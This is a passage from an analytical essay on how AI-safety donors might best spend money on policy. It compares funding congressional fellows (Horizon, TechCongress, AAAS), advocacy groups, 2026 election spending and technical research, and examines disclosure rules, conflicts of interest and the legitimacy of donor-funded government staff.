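If the Center for AI Policy cost $4 million ($200,000 a year for each of ten people over two years), each accepted edit cost about $1.3 million. But an edit matters only if the bill becomes law, and nobody knows how likely that was. The chance that a fellow changes an important decision is just as uncertain, so the table uses two sets of guesses.

| | Guesses that favour placements | Guesses that favour advocacy |
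|---|---|---|
| Chance that an additional fellow-year changes an important decision | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Cost of one change through placements | $9 million | $90 million |
| Chance that an edited bill becomes law | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Cost of one change through advocacy | $67 million | $7 million |

Placements come out about seven times better in the first column and 13 times worse in the second. By the break-even formula, a fellow needs a 1 in 150 chance of producing an equally valuable change if advocacy buys one for $67 million, and about a 1 in 15 chance if advocacy buys one for $7 million.

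Both columns are plausible. Most bills never get out of committee, but an edit to a provision in the annual defence bill might easily have a 1 in 5 chance of succeeding. A fellow on the right Senate committee might have a 1 in 20 chance of changing something important, while one who spends the year on broadband has almost no chance. The calculation also leaves out the fellow's later career and the advocates' contacts, and it counts all the changes as equally valuable. A donor's conclusion that one option is clearly more cost-effective would therefore depend mostly on which column they chose.

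### Are there too many researchers?

Green-Lowe thinks the field obviously has the wrong balance of researchers and advocates, so donors can do better than guess. In 2025, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The count came from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, treating policy analysts as researchers and government relations associates as advocates, but sorted managers and support staff by what their organisation did. The count excluded government employees, technical researchers and most professors and students.

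Green-Lowe then compares AI governance to building houses. A surveyor is useful to a crew of a thousand builders because each of them works a little better, but on a crew of two, the surveyor should help build. In AI policy the builders are the people who persuade officials, and Green-Lowe thinks most of the field should be doing that, with perhaps 10% or 20% drafting bills for them. Papers that comment on other people's proposals contribute less directly to legislation, and abstract theory is even less direct. Green-Lowe lists 11 policies that researchers had suggested, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

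Outsiders can't check the count, because Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people. Green-Lowe was cautious in leaving out 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and many British researchers whose work applies to America. But Green-Lowe also left out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, who would have lowered the ratio to 3.1 researchers per advocate, still a clear majority.

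It is less clear that this was a mistake. An advocate has to hold meetings one at a time, but every advocate and official can use the same good test or definition. More lobbying would not have given the Treasury a reliable way to identify advanced models for its investment rule. The surveyor comparison also assumes people can change jobs fairly easily, yet Green-Lowe says the best advocates are usually extroverts who like meeting strangers, which few researchers are.

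The randomised trials don't support a wholesale shift away from research either. The intervention that worked in Congress gave offices access to researchers, while the college lobbyists' emails to state legislators had no clear effect. Green-Lowe's argument is most convincing when applied to papers that don't name anyone who could act on them. A donor could reasonably stop paying for those and still fund research that an official has asked for.

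### Why funders held back

Advocacy can also succeed and do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written shortly before Joe Biden became president, explains that the grantmaker often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

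In the essay's example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt.

The same arithmetic applies to placements. If an additional fellow-year has a 1 in 20 chance of improving an important decision and a 1 in 40 chance of making one worse by the same amount, counting the harm doubles the cost of each net improvement from $9 million to $18 million.

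Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, was still giving a version of this reason several years later. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he explains that the organisation was very unsure how large the risks from AI were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. It had therefore put most of its AI money into training people and producing basic knowledge, rather than arguing for particular policies.

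Funders also worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or use up officials' patience. The Center for AI Policy tried to avoid partisanship by working with both parties. The former employee addresses the worry about patience by pointing out that Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after attending one of the group's demonstrations. One good experience can make a politician more willing to have another, but we can't learn much from this about the effect of a bad one.

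Green-Lowe replies that by 2025 people knew enough to act, because almost any rule that made a company get a second opinion before releasing a dangerous model would be better than none. This is fairly convincing for whistleblower protection or incident reporting, which would do limited damage if they turned out badly. It is less convincing for a licensing system, because Congress rarely repeals a major law outright. An expiry date in the bill would help keep a bad system from becoming permanent.

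Some of the caution may also have come from funders' backgrounds, since people tend to trust work they understand. Green-Lowe reviewed the staff of five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of about 19 researchers and five people with political experience. The classification was again Green-Lowe's own.

Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy, recommending $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has also hired someone with the experience Green-Lowe said was missing. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announces that Watney, who co-founded the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, will take over its US AI policy work and build a team for it. It is too early to say whether he will fund a group as outspoken as the Center for AI Policy.

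### What $117 million did in the 2026 elections

Other donors have put their money into elections. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million in 2026 to elect candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

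Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future supported 48, and 41 (85%) won, with two of its races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported these figures. The higher win rate isn't enough to conclude that Leading the Future spent its money better.

But many of its candidates ran in safe seats. If each of the 48 had an 85% chance of winning without help, about 41 would have won anyway, and the spending would have changed nothing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing *WIRED*, reports that the group gave most of its contributions to candidates already expected to win, and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

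Public First's record is equally hard to interpret. If its 17 candidates had an average 40% chance of winning without help, about seven would have won anyway, so the money bought three seats at roughly $20 million each. That would pay for about 45 additional fellow-years. If their average chance was 55%, the money bought less than one seat. Neither group has published its candidates' prior odds of winning, so there is no way to choose between these figures.

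The national mood makes the results even harder to interpret. Democrats won in places that had long seemed out of reach, including Texas and South Carolina, and many of them had campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both AI networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) summarises an *Intercept* analysis, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Their money can't have had much to do with most of the victories in November.

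Leading the Future had a sensible reason to concentrate on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the group thought money did more there to make a candidate known and to influence the candidate's views on AI. Its largest primary campaign was against the New York legislator Alex Bores, who lost by four points. The group spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him.

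This one result doesn't show how much either group's spending mattered. Public First's $15 million may have had no effect, or it may have turned a heavy defeat for Bores into a narrow one. Leading the Future spent $8 million and may have beaten him, but the favourite might have won without it.

The effect on other politicians could matter more than who won the seat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety. If a legislator dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, win rates wouldn't show it.

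Leading the Future may have been worse off for winning the race it cared about most. The defeat energised the other side. By 30 June, the nonprofit behind Public First had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. By October, Leading the Future had reported a quarter with no new donations (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

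Helping to elect a candidate doesn't guarantee that they will support the donors' policies, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

A few grateful members of Congress in the right places can be enough for Leading the Future to block a bill, while Public First needs the votes to pass one. So Leading the Future would probably get more for its money even if the two groups changed the same number of seats.

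A better evaluation would compare election results with each candidate's odds before the group spent anything, then track how the winners voted in office. If the group also chose at random which of two similar races to enter, researchers could separate the effect of its money from its skill at picking winners. Any group with tens of millions of dollars to spend could afford this.

### What technical research would have to achieve

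Technical research can make AI safer without changing any official's mind, for example by helping a developer notice that a model is deceiving it. It also receives much of the money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers.

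The best way to compare such grants with placements is to work out what the grants would have to achieve to do as much good. The table uses the cost of $447,000 per additional fellow-year and the two earlier guesses about fellows.

| Use of money | Amount | Additional fellow-years it could buy | Important policy changes needed to match placements, if a fellow-year has a 1 in 200 chance | The same, if the chance is 1 in 20 |
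|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (advocacy) | $3 million | 7 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Public First's support for Bores (election) | $15 million | 34 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI (research on AI trends) | $68 million | 152 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Redwood Research (technical) | $70 million | 157 | 0.8 | 8 |

With the lower odds, Redwood's grant would have to be worth about one important policy change to match funding these careers. That is easy to believe of an organisation whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. With the higher odds, the grant would have to be worth eight such changes, which is a lot to expect in two years. Public First's spending on Bores looks poor with the higher odds, because even if it had guaranteed his victory, that victory would have had to lead to nearly two important changes.

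No fellowship programme could have used $70 million. Horizon and TechCongress together spent about $8 million in 2024. If donors suddenly gave them nine times as much, they would have to accept much weaker applicants or persuade far more offices to take a fellow. It is more useful to compare what placements and technical research would each achieve with the next few million dollars. That comparison could favour placements even if technical research deserves most of the total.

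The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A law that requires developers to keep control of their models won't achieve much if nobody knows how, and developers may not use a good method of control if it is expensive and no law requires it. Technical work can also lead to influence, as it did for Ajeya Cotra after the Hugging Face attack.

### Is money still what's missing?

The Center for AI Policy closed because it could not raise enough money, but AI safety funding has since grown enormously. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, although some are guesses and some money may be counted twice. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave, of $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. If it comes, much of the money for restraining AI companies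 will rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, reports that Coefficient Giving extended a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. Organisations that are hiring have reason to say they need people, but they are unlikely to invent a shortage of applicants.

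Advocacy has historically been an exception to this abundance. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or roughly $20 million a year, though the true share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%. Public First alone spent three times that $20 million on the midterms. An advocacy group that failed to find donors in 2025 might well find them now.

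Conservative groups are a harder case. In 2024 lukeprog said that Open Philanthropy had spent years looking for right-of-centre AI policy work to recommend, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available but there were too few good proposals. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funder, had said it was not the right donor for some of this work, so part of the money would have to come from others. Oliver Habryka, who has since launched his own grant fund, replied that Good Ventures' reluctance was discouraging people from starting such groups. Both could be right, since few people will quit a job to start an organisation if they think its most likely donor will refuse.

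Political will is scarcer than money or staff. In another post in *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser called its absence the greatest barrier to reducing the risks. But he also argued that most concrete progress, such as controls on chip exports and the network of government AI safety institutes, came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Public pressure may get Congress to act on AI, but someone will still need to know what the law should require.

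Public pressure on Congress over AI is growing. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the anger is about electricity bills, jobs and data centres, so Congress could respond with several AI laws that do nothing about loss of control. Knowledgeable aides and advocates are therefore more valuable than they were in 2024, when most offices were not planning to pass any AI legislation.

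If people are now scarcer than money, value per dollar is no longer the best measure. Someone who can test advanced models could work for Redwood, Britain's AI Security Institute or a Senate committee. Even if a donor funds all three jobs, that person can take only one. A fellowship that takes a good researcher away from Redwood may do less good than its cost would lead a donor to expect, while one that recruits an engineer who had never considered AI safety adds to what the whole field can do.

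### What each donor is allowed to fund

A donor's choice also depends on the kind of money they are giving, because US limits on charities' lobbying and election work affect each kind differently.

| Source of money | Placements and research | Lobbying for a bill | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Cannot earmark money for it, but can give general support to a charity that does some | No |
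| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Usually only through a charity that stays within its limit | No |
| Personal money, with no tax deduction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Dustin Moskovitz's personal wealth at about $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, his and Cari Tuna's private foundation, at roughly $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. The foundation can pay for fellows but not for campaign advertisements. That restriction may explain part of the imbalance that Green-Lowe complains about, since a foundation that wants to influence AI policy can fund research much more easily than lobbying.

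Large donors can set up a separate organisation to get around this. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* describes a sister organisation of Coefficient Giving that can support social welfare groups and pay for lobbying. The organisation filed two lobbying reports of $110,000 each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1. Neither report lists a subject, so the lobbying may not have been about AI.

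Public First's nonprofit is also a social welfare group, so it can campaign on issues and pass money to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, so other donors had to pay for the campaigning. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic. But Axios' source says the company had given nothing after the first $20 million, which would make its share a quarter.

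An individual donor who saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given to charity can give $1 million to a fellowship programme at a net cost of $650,000. Gifts to a social welfare group aren't deductible, so for the same cost the group would get only $650,000. It would therefore have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. That disadvantage is much smaller than the hundredfold uncertainty in comparing placements with advocacy.

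Donors who claim no tax deduction lose no tax benefit by funding advocacy, so a small donor who thinks advocacy is neglected has an advantage over a foundation. A very rich donor who has both a foundation and personal money should pay for fellows and researchers from the foundation and save the personal money for lobbying and elections, if these are worth funding at all, because only personal money can pay for them.

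## Is it legitimate for donors to pay for people in government?

Critics see donor-funded fellowships as a way around the rules that limit other kinds of influence. They say a donor with a policy goal is paying someone to help make policy on that subject, and voters may never hear about it. For example, a private foundation has to pay a heavy tax if it lobbies for an AI bill, but it can pay for a fellowship whose fellows help write the bill. A House aide can't let a lobbyist buy lunch, but the aide's office can accept a colleague whose salary comes from donors.

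The donor can have influence without giving orders, by funding people who already agree with it, much as members hire aides who share their opinions. Some fellows will also hope to work later for a think tank or advocacy group that the same donor supports. Voters can remove the member, but they have no say over which subjects donors provide free experts on.

Defenders reply that Congress can't afford the experts it needs, that fellows answer to the member of Congress they work for, and that the practice is old. AAAS has paid for fellows in government for 50 years, and Travis Moore told Roll Call that he modelled TechCongress on a foundation's programme for medical professionals. Anyone who objects to outside money for AI experts should probably object to it for medical professionals too.

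### What reporters found about Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to make companies get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press and public.

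Politico inferred much more, portraying the fellows as part of a network, funded by Open Philanthropy, that was pushing Washington to focus on an AI apocalypse and might benefit the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress".

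Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that its OpenAI grant was not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

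These replies are fairly convincing against the charge that Open Philanthropy was trying to make money, but less so on policy, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its August 2022 recruitment document said the programme would consider candidates who shared that interest, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

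The host offices said their own people were in charge. A spokesperson for Heinrich said the senator decides policy and senior aides supervise the fellow. Young's fellow had little to do with AI, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. But supervision is least reassuring on the details where a fellow is most useful, such as the definition of an "advanced model", because the rest of the office may not know enough to question them.

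The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* followed in November 2025. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

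The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped, so the connection is inferred from timing. Many politicians with no interest in AI safety also support chip controls because of China.

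Neither investigation found a fellow who took instructions from a donor, or a passage of law that resulted from a donor's money. This doesn't clear Horizon, because reporters would struggle to find evidence of either even if it existed. The reporters did establish that Horizon's fellows had access to the offices that mattered most, as Horizon itself tells applicants.

### Fellows with money from AI companies

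Two months after Politico's first article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a similar arrangement involving tech companies. AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, enough to pay for roughly two of the six. Foundations, individuals and nonprofits, including Horizon, gave the rest.

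Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI, suggested the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023. He then wrote to friends at the companies to ask for money. By October the fellows were at work, two of them with Heinrich and Rounds, who already had fellows from Horizon. AAAS said the companies had no influence over which fellows it chose or where they worked.

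This is a clearer conflict of interest than Horizon's, because the companies stood to gain or lose money from the laws these offices were writing. Stretton compared it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie argued that anyone who wants good policy should talk to people who build the technology. That is true, but an office can talk to them without taking their employers' money.

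As an aide, Moore couldn't find anyone in Congress to answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he had to ask a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". By 2023 TechCongress was refusing corporate donations.

Ending all fellowships would still leave the companies with plenty of access. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million. Horizon spent $5.2 million in total in 2024. An office with its own expert is better able to question what lobbyists tell it, which is a good practical argument for fellowships but doesn't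 excuse hiding who pays for them.

### What the rules require and what they miss

Both chambers of Congress forbid private subsidies for official work but make an exception for fellowships. In the executive branch, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows an organisation to keep paying an employee it lends to an agency.

| | Senate | House | Executive branch, for staff on loan |
|---|---|---|---|
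| Public record of who pays | The fellow's supervisor reports the source and amount | None | None as a rule |
| Conflicts of interest | No work on issues related to the funder's interests | No duties that benefit the sponsor | No work on matters that affect the finances of the fellow or the fellow's employer |
| Who directs the work | The Senate office | The House office | The agency |

Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report a fellow's pay when the fellow starts, every quarter, and at the end. Fellows who stay more than 60 days and earn above a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must also disclose their own finances. Horizon pays senior fellows more than that threshold, though its base salary is below it.

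The biggest gap in the Senate Ethics Committee's current guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, is that it doesn't define a funder's "interests". If they include policy goals, a fellow whose donor wants AI regulation can't work on AI, and many other fellowships break the rule too. If only financial interests count, a donor can pay for help with any policy it doesn't profit from. Stretton takes the broad view. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) suggests the narrow one. In its example, a drug company pays for one of its scientists to spend a year at the Science Committee, which is allowed as long as the scientist doesn't work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

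One passage of the Senate guidance applies only to fellows whose money comes "primarily" from a single individual, company or industry. Technology companies gave the AAAS group 35% of its money, which is too little to meet that test, but Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied nearly all of Horizon's revenue in 2022. This wording therefore restricts the philanthropists more than Nvidia. Another passage on the same page omits "primarily", so an office could reasonably be unsure which to follow.

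The two chambers also allow fellowships only if their main purpose is to educate the fellow, not to get the office's work done. Hardly anyone treats them that way. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes Peter Winokur, an engineer who spent almost four years in Senator Harry Reid's office on $120,000 a year from an engineers' association and became the senator's energy and transport adviser. Donors and host offices value fellows for this kind of work, so a fellow who does what they want may be breaking the rule.

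Enforcement is also weak. The member's office decides whether a fellow has a conflict, and according to the House manual, House rules technically can't bind people who aren't House employees. POGO had no House forms to read, but it read all 2,014 Senate forms on file in April 2016 and found that about 27% didn't list who was paying.

POGO also reports that UT-Battelle, the company that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year from 2006. In 2015 Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the national laboratories from new controls on technology spending. POGO doesn't show that the fellow worked on the exemption, and Alexander might have pursued it anyway, since the laboratory is in Tennessee, the state he represented. But cases like this make people distrust the practice.

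Even an accurate disclosure form may not reveal the original donor. Some fellows in the AAAS programme named AAAS as the source of their pay, while others named the society that funded it. A Horizon fellow could truthfully write "Horizon", but Horizon's 2024 tax return doesn't name most of the original donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want specific policy outcomes, but outsiders can't check this without knowing who the donors are.

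David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Horizon could publish its large donors' names without waiting for a new rule, which would give it a much stronger answer to its critics. POGO wants the House to require reports and both chambers to put them online. The House adopts its rules anew with each Congress, and the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

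### Do fellows narrow the debate?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried in 2023 that attention to extinction risk would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Raji also expected licensing to protect the largest companies, since few others could meet the requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest, so it mattered a great deal which subject it chose. In a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Representative Ted Lieu said very few people were asking him to regulate facial recognition.

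Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation replied that Congress could deal with both kinds of risk. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, pointed out that people had dismissed its work on pandemics as speculative until COVID-19 arrived. Open Philanthropy argued that licensing rules for only the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare their smaller rivals. Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which doesn't fit the theory that the network was working for Anthropic.

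Later events suggest that the fellows had less control over the debate than their critics feared. Congress passed no licensing law. IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch backed a counter-campaign. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that important legislators softened their warnings. Lieu, who once said advanced AI left him "freaked out", was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

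Raji still has a point about donors choosing which subjects get specialists in the Senate. They chose biosecurity and advanced AI, and no comparable donor paid for specialists in civil rights. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that plenty of people in technology disagreed with the movement but had no funding or organisations to argue back. Funding experts on other harms would answer this objection better than removing the existing experts.

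### The backlash

Fellowships could also hurt the cause if people come to see AI safety as the project of a rich and secretive group. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's presence in Washington "an epic infiltration". Then in September 2026 the Trump administration also attacked the movement. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that one of its under secretaries called the ideology dangerous.

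These officials were attacking the whole movement, and they would probably have done so even if Horizon had never existed. They also haven't persuaded the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and that 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The backlash may damage people's careers more than it damages the idea. The government can adopt safety tests while refusing to employ anyone it associates with effective altruism, much as it removed Collin Burns for having worked at Anthropic. A fellow who wants to work for a Republican administration has to consider how Horizon's name will look on a CV. Most effective altruists lean left (70% in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites), so opponents could easily treat every fellow as a Democrat.

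Horizon's best protection is its record of working with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows it had placed with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Naming its donors would also help, because lawful funding looks like infiltration when a reporter has to uncover it.

### Whose agenda does the fellow serve?

Some fellows don't want what their donors want, though the critics have so far assumed they do. The Examiner found Horizon fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. People who understand AI well have often built it, and many of them are more excited by it than afraid of it. If fellows were chosen only for their technical knowledge, a donor who fears AI could end up paying for its defenders. But Zwetsloot says some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

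Disagreement of this kind makes fellowships more legitimate but less valuable to the donor. The donor has to subtract the changes it regrets from the ones it wanted, as with any grant that can do harm. If it regretted three of every ten changes, all of the same size, the net gain would be four, and each net improvement would cost two and a half times as much as if it had wanted all ten.

Other fellows will come to share their office's views, and those who want a permanent job have a strong incentive to fit in. Victoria Houed's year of broadband and antitrust work shows how completely an office can set a fellow's agenda.

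If an elected member assigns a donor-funded fellow to work unrelated to AI safety, the system is working as it should for voters, because the member got skilled help and decided how to use it. But a donor who hoped for progress on AI safety has mostly wasted the money. Donors could prevent this only by controlling what fellows do, which would break the rules and prove the critics right, so a donor who can't accept such disappointments should fund something else.

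A donor can test its own motives by asking whether it would still pay if the programme chose fellows purely for their skill and they held the same range of opinions as other experts. A donor that would still pay is funding knowledge, which the member can use however they choose. The objection is sound if the donor would pay only for fellows who agree with it, because it is then trying to buy influence.

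A fellow can follow the member's agenda and still do what the donor hoped, for instance by pointing out a bad definition before the member decides. The problem is choices the fellow makes without mentioning them, so a permanent aide should read the fellow's drafts and ask why each definition is worded as it is. The fellow should also tell the office what the donor would like to see in the bill.

### Could Congress pay for its own experts?

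Congress used to have its own technology staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. Committee leaders asked for the reports, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years and also gave quicker advice. Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in 1995 as part of their drive for smaller government.

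The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. That is about 12 times what Horizon and TechCongress together spent in 2024, but a tiny share of the federal budget. Max Moran (not the Texas congressman) is among those who want Congress to rebuild the office, in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026).

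Part of a replacement already exists in the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress, calls it "better than nothing". Other proposals would expand the team, give committees more money for staff, or create an office of specialists in how regulation works.

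Money for committee staff looks like the closest substitute for fellows. A central office can explain how developers test their models, but its researchers won't be present when two committees trade amendments. If each of roughly 40 committees hired one AI specialist for the majority and one for the minority, at the House median salary of $129,500, salaries would total about $10 million a year. That is slightly more than donors already spend on the two fellowships.

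Keeping more of the existing fellows would be cheaper still. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. In a group of 16, that leaves about five people who want to stay and can't. At the median salary for a Senate legislative assistant, Congress could employ all five for less than $500,000 a year. Hiring them would also solve a problem that worries Kosar more than conflicts of interest: most fellows leave just as they are becoming useful and take their knowledge with them.

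A new majority could abolish the posts of publicly paid experts, as happened in 1995, and the experts might give less attention to loss of control than some donors would like. But they would owe nothing to a donor, and their salaries would be public. Even the people who run fellowships would prefer this. Zwetsloot hopes programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the AAAS fellows, said more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows.

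Kosar points out that Congress could fund its own experts whenever it wanted. Few members want to argue for it, because many voters think Congress already has too many staff. A wealthy donor who wants Congress to understand AI, whatever it then decides, could use personal money to campaign for a budget for these experts. If the campaign succeeded, the donor would no longer have any say in who the experts were.
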